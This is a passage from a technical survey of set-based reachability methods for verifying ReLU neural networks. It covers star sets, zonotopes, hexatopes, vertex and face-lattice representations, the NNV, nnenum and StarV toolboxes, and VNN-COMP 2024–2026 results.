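The published table and the paper's text disagree in two places. The table's "UNSAT" column counts the networks proved safe, meaning that no unsafe input exists, but the text uses "UNSAT" for unsafe networks. According to the text, DeepPoly also proved 19 of the 45 networks safe for property 3, while the table lists 10. The table's figure is more plausible because it and the 35 inconclusive cases listed beside it add up to 45.

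Exact star sets were 21 times faster than Reluplex on property 3 and 25 times faster on property 4. Running on four cores explains at most a fourfold speedup, so star sets had a clear advantage even per core, which they lacked in the 2019 single-core test. One likely reason is that NNV had begun to estimate neuron ranges from the ranges of α, which avoids many linear programs.

ReluVal, which never builds an exact reachable set, was faster still, by a factor of 3 on property 3 and 17 on property 4. The exact set that the star-set program computes is useful for testing further unsafe sets or listing all counterexamples, but it was not worth the extra time for a single yes-or-no question on networks with five inputs.

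The approximate star set was about 25 times faster than the exact method and proved roughly 70% of the safe networks safe. The zonotope was faster still but proved almost none. Precision clearly mattered on these two properties, though approximate star sets can also be too loose. Antal and colleagues tested eight networks that control a hovering drone, with two properties each. The exact method proved nine of the 16 cases safe, found three unsafe and ran out of time on four. The approximate star set did not prove any case safe, not even two that the exact method proved safe in 0.1 and 0.5 seconds.

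Tran and colleagues' 2019 paper also measured robustness on networks that read handwritten digits, where every one of the 784 pixels could vary. They searched for the largest change per pixel that each method could prove harmless for one image:

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Zonotope | DeepPoly | Approximate star set | Exact star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 | at least 0.0058 |
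| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 | timed out |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | timed out |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | timed out |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | timed out |

The approximate star set gave the best bound of the three over-approximations on every network with more than one hidden layer, up to 24% better than the zonotope's. It made no difference on the single-layer networks. The exact method handled only the smallest network, and above 0.0058 it produced too many star sets and ran out of memory.

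### Hexatopes and octatopes

Restricting P to inequalities that a faster algorithm can handle also reduces the time spent on linear programs. Bak, Dohmen and colleagues proposed two such restrictions. In a hexatope, each inequality of P limits the difference between two coordinates, αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b. An extra coordinate fixed at zero lets the same form limit single coordinates. An octatope also allows limits on sums, so its inequalities have the form ±αᵢ ± αⱼ ≤ b. In two dimensions, the inequalities of a hexatope define a shape with at most six sides, and those of an octatope define one with at most eight. The hexagon from the running example fits the hexatope form, since its sides limit y₁, y₂ and y₁ − y₂.

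Maximising a linear function under difference constraints is equivalent to a transport problem called minimum-cost flow. Each coordinate becomes a place, and each inequality αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b becomes a road from place j to place i that costs b per unit carried. The function's coefficients determine how much each place needs or supplies, and the lowest total cost equals the maximum. To maximise 2y₁ − y₂ over the hexagon, place 1 needs two units, place 2 supplies one, and the place for the fixed zero supplies the other unit. Both direct roads to place 1 cost 2 per unit, so the maximum is 4, reached at the corner (2, 0).

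Octatopes reduce to the same problem if the program writes each αᵢ as (βᵢ − γᵢ)/2 and turns every inequality into difference constraints on the new variables. An octatope is therefore a hexatope with twice as many generators. With the same number of generators, octatopes can represent more shapes than hexatopes.

Bak and colleagues cite a textbook claim that a simplex method specialised for flow problems is 200 to 300 times faster than the ordinary one. They also note that flow problems have strongly polynomial algorithms, while nobody knew of one for general linear programs at the time.

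Affine maps do not change P, so they are as easy to apply as with any star set. Cuts are again harder, because each one adds an inequality with arbitrary coefficients, which rarely has the permitted form. The verifier must then enclose the result by tightening every permitted inequality, each of which can require a separate linear program. The number of permitted inequalities grows with the square of the number of coordinates.

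Hexatopes and octatopes therefore cannot replace star sets in the exact algorithm. Bak and colleagues used them as filters in the same role as the zonotope, to avoid computing ranges for neurons that are clearly stable. For property 3 on network 1-6, the numbers of linear programs were:

| Filter | For neuron ranges | For tightening after cuts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
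| Zonotope, ignoring cuts | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotope, tightened | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

The octatope came closest to the 1,886 unavoidable range computations, but its total was higher than with no filter. The same happened on all seven instances that Bak and colleagues tested, and the zonotope that ignored cuts always had the lowest total. Linear programs vary in difficulty, so these totals are only a rough guide to running time.

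The flow algorithm was also slower in practice. On one network it took 1.9 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.17 for the commercial solver Gurobi on the same constraints, and it failed on about 0.65% of calls because of numerical problems. The flow solver came from a general-purpose Python library, so these results reflect the software as well as the method. Bak and colleagues expect better flow solvers and better tightening methods to make octatopes worthwhile. Tightening seems to be the bigger obstacle, because its linear programs include the arbitrary inequality from the cut. This means they are not flow problems, and a faster flow solver would not help.

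## Storing vertices and faces, 2019 onward

Star sets require linear programs to find a neuron's exact range, whereas a list of vertices gives it directly. But the list alone doesn't show which vertices share an edge, so cutting the polytope is slow. From 2019, two groups stored vertices explicitly and handled the missing edges differently. One restricted its tool, SyReNN, to polygons, where the order of the vertices gives the edges. The other stored the polytope's faces along with its vertices.

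### Two-dimensional slices of the input space

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, divide a two-dimensional region of inputs into polygons on which the network is affine. The region can lie in a space with thousands of dimensions. For example, three images define a triangle that contains all their weighted averages. SyReNN lists the corners of each polygon in counter-clockwise order, so every edge joins two consecutive corners.

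For an affine map, the program multiplies each corner by W and adds b. The division into polygons stays the same. At a ReLU neuron, the program checks the sign of the neuron's input at every corner. If no two corners have opposite signs, the whole polygon lies on one side and needs no cut. Otherwise, the boundary crosses from one sign to the other at exactly two places. On an edge from v to w where the neuron's input is s at v and t at w, the crossing point is

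v + (w − v) · s/(s − t).

The network up to that layer is affine on the polygon, so the same fraction locates the point in the input plane. SyReNN keeps the input corners, so it records which inputs produce each final piece. Cutting the polygon requires one walk around it and no linear programs.

If the permitted outputs form a convex set, such as all outputs that label an image as a five, checking the network's outputs at the corners is enough. Property 3 of ACAS Xu permits any output where "clear of conflict" is not the lowest score, and these outputs form a non-convex set. A program would therefore have to cut each final polygon by the four inequalities of U and check whether anything remained.

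### Storage and rounding error in half-spaces

Sotoudeh and Thakur rejected half-spaces for two reasons besides the difficulty of affine maps. One was the storage they require. In a layer of 50 neurons, a flat polygon with four corners can be stored as a list of vertices using 200 numbers. Describing it with half-spaces takes 48 equalities and four inequalities, each with 50 coefficients and a constant, for a total of 2,652 numbers.

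The other problem was floating-point error. Rounding a coefficient tilts the boundary of a half-space, and the error grows with distance. If a slope is off by 0.000001, the boundary is off by 0.001 at a distance of 1,000. Ideally the boundary would be most accurate near the polytope, but Sotoudeh and Thakur knew of no efficient way to choose coefficients that would achieve this. They also found that the errors quickly compounded, because each layer computes new inequalities from the old ones. Rounding a vertex, by contrast, only moves that vertex slightly.

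Even a small movement can leave out some reachable outputs, so SyReNN is not strictly sound. In *SyReNN*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) suggest computing with exact fractions or rechecking the finished result at higher precision. Rounding outwards, as DeepZ does, would turn the flat polygon into a thin polytope with many dimensions, which their algorithm cannot process.

In a longer version of the paper from 2023, Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur measured how slow it was to compute with half-spaces. Fourier–Motzkin elimination took over 0.1 seconds to map one polygon through the first ACAS Xu layer. Repeating this for about 30,000 pieces would take almost an hour, while SyReNN finished the whole computation in about 0.1 seconds. This comparison overstates how slow half-spaces are, because the map from a two-dimensional slice into 50 neurons normally preserves the slice's dimension, so substitution would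 work without elimination. The researchers also tried avoiding elimination by keeping every neuron as a variable, but the solver Gurobi took over 0.3 seconds to find a single piece. Neither test used the much smaller, two-variable linear programs that a star set would need.

### What SyReNN computed

The main experiment mapped the advice of an ACAS Xu network over eight slices of its input space. In each slice, the intruder's position varied while its heading and both speeds stayed fixed. The slices contained between 30,769 and 38,965 pieces. The 2021 version took 10 to 13 seconds per slice on 16 cores, and the 2023 version took about 0.1 seconds on a different machine.

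Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur also ran DeepPoly on the same slices. With each slice divided into 625 parts, it took 25 to 28 seconds and left most of the interesting region undecided. With 10,000 parts, it took about seven minutes and was still imprecise. DeepPoly was about three times slower in these tests than in the 2021 ones, so SyReNN's hundredfold speed-up probably came from better software rather than the new machine. The SyReNN results are exact, but they cover only two of the five inputs, so they can't prove a property such as property 3, where all five vary.

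The 2023 paper also covers image classifiers, where each slice is a triangle between three images. MNIST images have 784 dimensions and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. The program cuts all the polygons by one neuron at a time so that the GPU can compute the neuron's sign at every corner in one batch.

| Network | ReLU neurons | Pieces | CPU time (s) | GPU time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 210 | 7,852 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
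| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 1,610 | 460,236 | 5.40 | 1.76 |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 665,990 | 78.27 | 3.70 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 430,502 | 9.12 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 × 200 | 1,810 | 1,523,301 | 25.28 | 4.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 295,888 | 19.60 | 1.92 |

On the widest MNIST network, splitting took only 11 of the 78 seconds on the CPU. Nearly all the rest must have gone into affine maps. Each vertex takes little time to map, but hundreds of thousands of them had to go through 500-by-500 matrices. On the GPU, the affine maps took almost no time.

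The 2019 paper tested controllers for three physical systems, each with two state variables, to check whether the system could become unsafe within a given number of control steps. In one hour, SyReNN's method verified 25 steps for a quadcopter and 13 for a satellite, while Reluplex verified six and four. For a pendulum, SyReNN's method found a violation at step 51, while Reluplex reached only step 2. SyReNN's method starts each step from the reachable set of the previous one, but Reluplex has to start over for each number of steps.

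The algorithm extends to more dimensions. To cut a polytope, the program cuts each of its facets, which means cutting the facets of those facets, and so on down to the edges. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this and found that keeping track of all the faces took too much work.

### Face lattices

In *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) track the faces of each polytope. These are its vertices, its edges and so on up to its facets, and the face lattice records which faces contain which. An injective affine map, which never sends two different points to the same place, moves the vertices but leaves the lattice unchanged, so only the cuts at unstable neurons require combinatorial work.

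To make a cut, the program labels each vertex positive, negative or zero according to the neuron's input there. A face with both positive and negative vertices splits into two faces of the same dimension, with a new face of one dimension lower between them. Every other face stays whole. For example, a plane that separates one corner of a tetrahedron from the other three cuts three edges, creating three new vertices. It also cuts three triangles, creating three new edges that surround one new triangle.

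The square from the opening example has corners (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The first neuron's input, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1, has the values 3, 1, −1 and 1 at these corners. It changes sign only along the two edges that meet at (−1, −1). On each of these edges, y₁ is 1 at one end and −1 at the other, so it is zero at the midpoints, (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A new edge joins these points and divides the square into a pentagon and a triangle.

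The layer's affine map sends the pentagon's corners to (3, −1), (1, 1), (0, 0), (0, −2) and (1, −3), and the triangle's to (0, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −2). These are the two parts of the earlier diamond. Corners that shared an edge before the map still share one.

The ReLU then sets y₁ to zero on the triangle, and this map is not injective. It moves the corners to (0, 0), (0, −1) and (0, −2), which lie on one segment. Since (0, −1) is no longer a corner, the stored lattice no longer describes the image.

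Yang and colleagues solve this by leaving the lattice in the input space. For each piece they store the part of the input set that produces it, together with a matrix M and a vector d, so that the current layer's values are Mx + d. To flatten the triangle, the program clears the first row of M and the first entry of d. The triangle itself keeps its three corners and edges. If a later neuron has weights w and bias θ, it switches where

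w·(Mx + d) + θ = 0.

This is a line in the input plane, and the program cuts the original triangle along it.

Star sets handle affine maps the same way, but they must solve linear programs to find a neuron's range, while the lattice method evaluates the neuron at each vertex. Both methods can recover every unsafe input.

Yang and colleagues tested the lattice method on properties 1 to 4 of ACAS Xu and report that it was significantly faster than Reluplex, Marabou and NNV. They also ran it on networks with up to 3,822 ReLU neurons but only two or three inputs. They acknowledge that the lattice becomes complicated in high dimensions.

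### Facet-vertex incidence and Veritex

A five-dimensional box has 32 vertices but 243 faces, counting the box itself. For a network with 20 inputs, the input box has about a million vertices and 3.5 billion faces. To avoid storing every face, *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence* (Yang, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) uses a table with one row per facet and one column per vertex. An entry is 1 if the vertex lies on the facet and 0 otherwise. A cube's table has six rows and eight columns, with three 1s in each column. The table for the 20-input box has about 42 million entries.

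The table still determines every face. For instance, two vertices share an edge exactly when no third vertex lies on all the facets they have in common. Finding edges this way takes more work than looking them up in a lattice, but the table is far smaller. Injective affine maps also leave the table unchanged.

The number of pieces can still double at every unstable neuron. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi et al., 2021) reduces this growth by combining exact splitting with an over-approximation called V-zono, which adds zonotope-style generators to a list of vertices. The program drops any piece that the over-approximation shows cannot reach U, and splits the others further. It also follows one branch to the end before starting the next, so it never has to hold all the pieces in memory. Together, these changes made the analysis about five times faster than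 the exact method and halved its memory use.

Veritex, which Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues presented in *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks* at a 2022 workshop, combines face lattices, incidence tables and V-zono. It can compute the exact reachable set and all the unsafe inputs, then use the results to retrain an unsafe network without the original training data.

In *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023) present another exact method, which also takes its input set as a list of vertices. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on ACAS Xu, especially other reachability methods.

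### Searching for violations with a fixed number of vertices

A program needs to find only one reachable output in U to prove a network unsafe. *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore follows one randomly chosen branch at a time and allows it to shrink. At each unstable neuron, it keeps the vertices on one side of the cutting plane. It replaces each vertex on the other side with a single point, chosen from those where the plane crosses the lines joining that vertex to the kept ones.

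To keep the positive side of the square above, the program could replace (−1, −1) with (−1, 0). This gives a quadrilateral with an area of 3, while the exact pentagon has an area of 3.5. The program doesn't need edge information, because a point inside the polytope is as reachable as a corner. The number of vertices never increases, and every remaining point is a true output.

Liang and colleagues tested UR4NNV on 44 ACAS Xu instances, of which 43 are unsafe. UR4NNV found 39 of the violations, Marabou found all 43, and exact star sets found 37 with a limit of 12 hours per instance. On the 36 instances of property 2, UR4NNV took about 1,000 seconds in total and Marabou took 44,000. But UR4NNV's search is random, and Liang and colleagues counted a violation as found if any of 20 one-minute runs succeeded. They also compared it only with verifiers, which must also be able to prove safety. A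 fairer comparison would be with other search methods, such as the sampling tool SobolBox.

UR4NNV seems more useful as a first step. When Liang and colleagues passed only the unresolved instances to Marabou, the total time fell from 52,515 to 10,861 seconds, with all 44 instances still resolved.

If UR4NNV finds no violation, it reports that the network is safe with a "confidence level". This is the share of randomly sampled outputs that lie inside the convex hull of the pieces it has explored, which is the smallest convex set containing them. The level was about 80% in one test and 40% in two others. It is not the probability that the network is safe, and even a level of 100% would not prove safety, because the convex hull can cover outputs from pieces that the program never visited.

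### Why image-sized input sets are out of reach

All these methods start from the vertices of the input set, and an n-dimensional box has 2ⁿ vertices. The box has 128 vertices if seven pixels of a digit image can vary, and about 10²³⁶ if all 784 can. The incidence table doesn't help, because it has a column for every vertex. UR4NNV's fixed vertex count doesn't help either, because it equals the number of vertices in the starting set. SyReNN can analyse image networks only because its slices are two-dimensional.

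Choosing an input set with fewer vertices only postpones the problem. A simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, has 785 vertices in 784 dimensions. But every pair of them is joined by an edge, so one cut that separates 392 vertices from the other 393 creates 392 × 393 = 154,056 new vertices.

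## The toolboxes and their measured performance, 2020 to 2026

By 2026, most set-based verifiers stored star sets or zonotopes, which avoid long vertex lists and turn an affine map into a matrix product. Their speed then depended mainly on how they handled unstable neurons and how many linear programs they solved. In the annual competitions they were competitive on several small benchmarks, but α,β-CROWN, which bounds neuron values without storing a reachable set, won overall.

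### What each toolbox stores

| Toolbox | Sets | Affine map | ReLU | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Parametric Toolbox | Polytopes | Often a conversion between half-spaces and vertices | Left to the user's program | Left to the user's program |
| NNV | Mainly star sets | Multiply centre and generators | Split, or one star set with triangles | Feed-forward, convolutional, recurrent, graph and others |
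| nnenum | Star sets with an enclosing zonotope | The same | Over-approximate first, split if needed | ReLU networks, including convolutional ones |
| CORA | Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes | The same | Enclose the curve, split if needed | Feed-forward and convolutional, also with sigmoid or tanh |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes, through its LazySets library | The same | Enclose the curve | Feed-forward controllers |
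| StarV | Star sets, also in sparse and probabilistic forms | The same | Split, or one star set | Feed-forward, convolutional and recurrent |

The Multi-Parametric Toolbox is the polytope library that Xiang and colleagues used in 2017. Bak and colleagues cite it as an example of software whose affine maps scale badly.

LazySets is named for its "lazy" operations, which let it store an affine map as an unevaluated expression and compute only what a later query needs. JuliaReach combines it with other libraries that simulate physical systems.

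NNV, from Vanderbilt University, has grown the most. According to the version history on NNV's website, the 2020 release covered feed-forward and convolutional networks, as well as networks that control physical systems. The 2023 release added support for recurrent networks, networks that label every pixel of an image, and the verification competitions' standard file formats. Version 3, from 2026, added support for video, graphs, fairness properties and uncertain weights.

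Most of these additions reuse the star set. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a common template with a centre, generators and a predicate polytope, where the centre and generators can be arrays of any shape. For a video, each is a four-dimensional array indexed by height, width, colour channel and frame. A new type of input data requires new code for some layers, but the rules for combining generators stay the same.

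One variant, ModelStar, puts the uncertainty in the weights. Suppose the input x is fixed and one layer's weight matrix is W + α₁E₁ + α₂E₂, where E₁ and E₂ each mark one uncertain weight. The layer computes

Wx + b + α₁E₁x + α₂E₂x,

which is a star set with generators E₁x and E₂x. The result is exact for a single uncertain layer and a fixed input. If x also varies, or a later layer is uncertain too, products of unknowns appear and the program has to over-approximate.

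Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on a digit classifier with five hidden layers. They let every weight in one layer move by 0.2% of that layer's weight range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. ModelStar proved that the classification stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method, Certificated-Robust, proved this for 13. Wide layers are a problem because every uncertain weight can add a variable to later linear programs.

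NNV 3 also has a probabilistic mode for networks that are too large to analyse exactly. It runs the network on sampled inputs and uses conformal inference, a statistical method, to construct a set that contains a new random output with a chosen probability. The computation time scales with the time needed to run the network, but the result is not a proof like those from the other methods, because a rare violation can lie outside the set.

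StarV, a Python toolbox from the University of Florida and Toyota, reimplements many of NNV's star-set methods. The main novelty in *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues) is a star set whose inputs follow a truncated Gaussian distribution. If some pieces of the reachable set overlap the unsafe set, StarV can compute how likely a violation is. Its exact mode still has to follow every piece, while a faster mode drops unlikely pieces and returns lower and upper bounds on the probability.

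### How nnenum reduced the time per piece

In their 2020 study of nnenum, Bak and colleagues made the clearest measurements of what makes star sets fast. They started from the exact star-set algorithm, added one optimisation at a time, and ran each version on the 180 ACAS Xu instances of properties 1 to 4, with a limit of ten minutes per instance. All versions explore the same tree of pieces, so on a safe network they differ only in the work per piece.

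The counts below come from the study's appendix. The last two columns follow network 1-1, which is safe for both properties.

| Version | Instances solved | Property 3 (s) | Property 1 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 90 | 561 | timed out |
| Depth-first search | 124 | 526 | timed out |
| Direct minimum and maximum | 131 | 232 | 399 |
| Stored sample point | 147 | 116 | 166 |
| Zonotope filter | 147 | 80 | 159 |
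| Ranges for a whole layer at once | 152 | 58 | 129 |
| Shrinking the zonotope after cuts | 166 | 58 | 50 |
| Twelve threads | 180 | 12 | 10 |

The original star-set algorithm searches in nearly breadth-first order, finishing one layer for all pieces before starting the next. Depth-first search always continues with the piece furthest through the network. The 34 additional instances it solved were all violations of property 2, where the program can stop as soon as one piece reaches the unsafe set. On safe networks, the search order made little difference to the running time because the program has to visit every piece. Depth-first search also keeps far fewer pieces waiting in memory.

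The first version checked whether a neuron was unstable by making two copies of the star set, adding "input ≥ 0" to one and "input ≤ 0" to the other, and testing both for emptiness. The next version minimised and maximised the neuron's input over the original set. This also took two linear programs, but it avoided the copying and roughly halved the time on the harder instances.

**A stored sample point.** The tool then kept one point from each star set and moved it through the network along with the set. If a neuron's input is positive at that point, its maximum over the set must be positive too, so the tool solves one linear program, for the minimum, instead of two. This roughly halved the time again and brought 16 more instances within the time limit.

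The next addition was a filter that used an enclosing zonotope and ignored all cuts, so linear programs were needed only for the neurons its bounds left undecided. The filter helped most on easy instances but did not increase the total number solved, and on some hard instances it was slightly slower than using the sample point alone. After many cuts, the zonotope is so much larger than the star set that it rarely rules anything out.

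**Ranges for a whole layer.** Before this step, the program computed a neuron's range only when it reached that neuron. Suppose neuron 10 is stable but neurons 1 to 3 are not. Splitting at those three gives up to eight pieces, and the program would check neuron 10 on each. Computing all ranges right after the affine map reduces this to one check, because a neuron that is stable on a set is stable on every part of it. This adds work for neurons that turn out to be unstable, but the step was a net gain.

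**Shrinking the zonotope.** The star set and the zonotope have the same centre and generators, and differ only in the allowed values of α. After a cut, the program can therefore shrink the zonotope's box of α values. If α₁ and α₂ both start between −1 and 1 and the cut keeps only α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1, neither can be negative, so the box loses three quarters of its area. Bak and colleagues tried two methods. One used linear programs to find the smallest box containing all the α values that satisfy every cut so far, and the other used only the newest cut and a few lines of arithmetic. The simpler method solved 166 instances and the more accurate one solved 157.

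Running twelve threads on a six-core laptop, nnenum solved all 180 instances, the slowest in 408 seconds. Bak and colleagues describe this as the first time any method had verified all 180, each in under ten minutes on a laptop.

The time per piece had fallen to about 1.4 milliseconds on network 4-2 with property 2, where a single thread processed 484,555 pieces in 655 seconds. A 48-core server finished the same instance in about 15 seconds.

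### How much of this came from the representation

NNV's original program also used exact star sets. On the same laptop, it solved 90 of the 180 instances within ten minutes each, all from properties 3 and 4. On property 9, which applies only to network 3-3, it took 12,576 seconds, 143 times as long as nnenum's 88 seconds. Both programs processed 338,600 pieces.

That factor is unrelated to the choice of set, and it is larger than the average factor of 70 between star sets and polytopes in 2019. It doesn't overturn the 2019 result, which came from one group running both methods on the same machine, but a gap of this size between two unrelated programs is weak evidence about their representations. Bak and colleagues make a similar point about property 9. The NNV result alone would suggest that over-approximation and refinement beat exact enumeration there, but with nnenum the opposite holds.

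nnenum's speed-up over NNV also depended on the instance. It was 52-fold on property 5 and 38-fold on property 10, but there was hardly any difference on the easiest instances, partly because nnenum took about 0.6 seconds to start.

Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, solved 173 of the 180 instances and was far faster than nnenum on property 1. This property is violated only if an output exceeds 1,500, and on network 1-1 that output never reaches 1, so very rough bounds are enough to prove safety. Neurify took 0.1 seconds, while nnenum took 10 because it has to visit every piece, however far away the unsafe set is. On properties 2 to 4, nnenum was generally faster whenever an instance took more than about two seconds.

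Using only a single over-approximate star set did not help much either. NNV's version of that method proved 68 of the 180 instances, and nnenum's exact method was already quick on all of them. The largest saving was 1.9 seconds, from 3.1 to 1.2.

All of these experiments used networks with five inputs. Bak and colleagues also ran nnenum on image networks with hundreds of inputs, and it worked when the permitted changes were small enough. But they considered exact enumeration the wrong approach for such networks because the number of pieces grows too quickly. Later versions of nnenum try over-approximations first and split only when those fail.

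### ImageStars and convolutional networks

For image networks, the affine map again takes a lot of computation, but for a different reason. A star set can pass exactly through a convolutional layer, which slides small filters over an image, but writing the layer as a matrix W would waste a lot of memory and computation.

VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, takes 150,528 numbers as input, three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels. Its first layer applies 64 filters of 27 weights each, so it has only 1,728 weights plus biases, but it produces about 3.2 million outputs. Written as a full matrix, this layer would have about 480 billion entries, nearly all of them zero.

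In 2020 NNV introduced the ImageStar, which stores the centre and every generator as images. NNV applies the convolution with its bias to the centre and without the bias to each generator, and leaves the predicate polytope unchanged.

Take a strip of four grey pixels with brightness (2, 5, 5, 1), where the second pixel can vary by up to 1 either way. The centre is the strip itself, and the only generator is (0, 1, 0, 0). Let the filter subtract each pixel from its left neighbour and add 1. It turns the centre into (−2, 1, 5) and the generator into (−1, 1, 0), so the outputs are

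(−2 − α, 1 + α, 5), with α between −1 and 1.

The first output is always negative and the other two never are, so the next ReLU needs no split. For each generator in VGG16's first layer, the same procedure takes about 87 million multiplications, compared with 480 billion for the full matrix.

Memory is the next limit. If 3,000 pixels can each vary in brightness, the set has 3,000 generators, and after the first layer each is an array of 3.2 million numbers. Storing them all in 32-bit precision takes about 39 GB. But each pixel affects at most 576 of those outputs, nine positions for each filter, so the rest of its generator is zero.

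StarV exploits this with SparseImageStars, which flatten each image into a column and store only the non-zero entries and their positions. The column no longer shows which pixels are neighbours, so StarV shifts the stored positions to compute the convolution without rebuilding the images. Tran and colleagues report that StarV can verify VGG16 on a local computer when up to 3,000 pixels are attacked, and that CROWN, Marabou, DeepPoly and nnenum cannot.

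Results from the 2026 VNN-COMP contest qualify that comparison. Its 18 VGG16 instances range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, proved all 18. PyRAT, a verifier built on zonotopes, proved 15. NNV and nnenum, which both use ImageStars, entered but solved none. StarV did not take part, and its own tests used different perturbations and hardware, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict. The contest results do show that other methods can now handle large input sets on VGG16.

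### The VNN-COMP results

In VNN-COMP 2024, α,β-CROWN came first among eight tools, PyRAT second, nnenum fourth, NNV fifth and CORA seventh (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). According to Ladner and colleagues, verifiers that propagate linear bounds on a GPU and split the problem when the bounds are too loose did best in both 2025 and 2026.

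The main track in 2026 had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organisers then scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Main approach | Score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds | 2,344 | 3,164 |
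| 2 | vibecheck | Mixed | 2,279 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes | 1,814 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Logic solver with bounds | 1,726 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets | 1,150 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | Zonotopes | 1,056 | 1,776 |
| 8 | n2v | Star sets | 985 | 1,677 |
| 11 | nnenum | Star sets | 489 | 1,378 |

The group behind nnenum also built Vibecheck, in about two months and mostly with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck combines linear bounds with zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming. It had no incorrect results.

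The gap between the tools varies a lot with the benchmark. The next table includes only instances that a tool reported safe, since finding a violation usually doesn't require a reachable set. A zero means the team entered the benchmark but proved no instances safe, and a dash means it did not enter.

| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NNV | CORA | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 139 | 130 | 137 | 139 |
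| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts) | 400–800 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| MetaRoom (small camera movements) | 5,376 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 90 | 50 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 30 | 418 | 387 | 254 | 258 | 262 |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 1–308 | 194 | 163 | 31 | 0 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 127 | 88 | 93 | 0 | – |
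| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 9,408 | 139 | 75 | 80 | 0 | – |
| LSNC (drone stability) | 6 | 68 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| VGG16 | 150,528 | 18 | 15 | 0 | – | 0 |

On the first three benchmarks, the set-based tools match α,β-CROWN or come close. They fall behind on the deep image classifiers in CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 17 or more convolutional layers. The number of inputs alone does not explain the pattern. LSNC has six inputs and a very small network, yet NNV and PyRAT proved none of its instances. MetaRoom has over 5,000 inputs but was easy for most tools because the camera barely moves.

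Tools that solve the same instances can take very different amounts of time. On the 45 instances of ACAS Xu property 1, PyRAT took 1 to 3 seconds, CORA 2 to 8, and nnenum 1 to 78. NNV took 19 to 98 seconds and timed out on one instance. The scores do not reflect these differences because the contest gives no bonus for speed.

### What the scores say about set representations

The scores measure whole programs, not the set representation alone. On ACAS Xu, nnenum proved all 139 safe instances, NNV proved 130, and n2v, a new Python version of NNV by the same group, proved 80. All three tools use star sets, so that choice cannot explain the differences between their scores.

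PyRAT and CORA both use zonotopes, but PyRAT proved 1,586 instances over the whole track and CORA proved 878. CORA's entry relied mainly on polynomial zonotopes in 2024. By 2026 it was using ordinary zonotopes, with large batches on a GPU and the refinement step that discards safe parts of the input set.

SuperSimple, a baseline that one organiser wrote, uses the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN but never splits. It proved 544 instances, fewer than any of the set-based tools above, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The winner's advantage therefore depends on splitting and on bounding a very large number of subproblems quickly, as well as on linear bounds.

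A tool's total score depends partly on how many benchmarks its team enters. nnenum's team entered only 12 of the 24, so it could score at most about 1,200. Every benchmark has equal weight, so the 12 instances of one control benchmark count as much as safeNLP's 1,080.

Penalties for incorrect answers can cancel most of the points a tool earns. On safeNLP, nnenum earned 8,410 points for correct answers and lost 8,100 for 54 incorrect ones, leaving it with a score of 2.9 out of 100. The published counts combine wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples, so these 54 cases need not be false proofs. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to lie exactly within the input set. Linear programs tend to return points on the boundary, where rounding can push them just outside, which may have caused some of the penalties. Without any penalties, nnenum would have scored about 130 points more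 overall and still finished eleventh.

False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. The organisers can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but they can show that a "safe" answer is wrong only if somebody finds a violation. ACT, a tool that finished tenth, reported all 200 instances of a benchmark on vision transformers (another type of image network) as safe, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known violations and warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the scoring offers little protection against wrong ones. Because of ACT's answers, α,β-CROWN scored 38.5 points lower, which accounts for most of its shortfall from 2,400.

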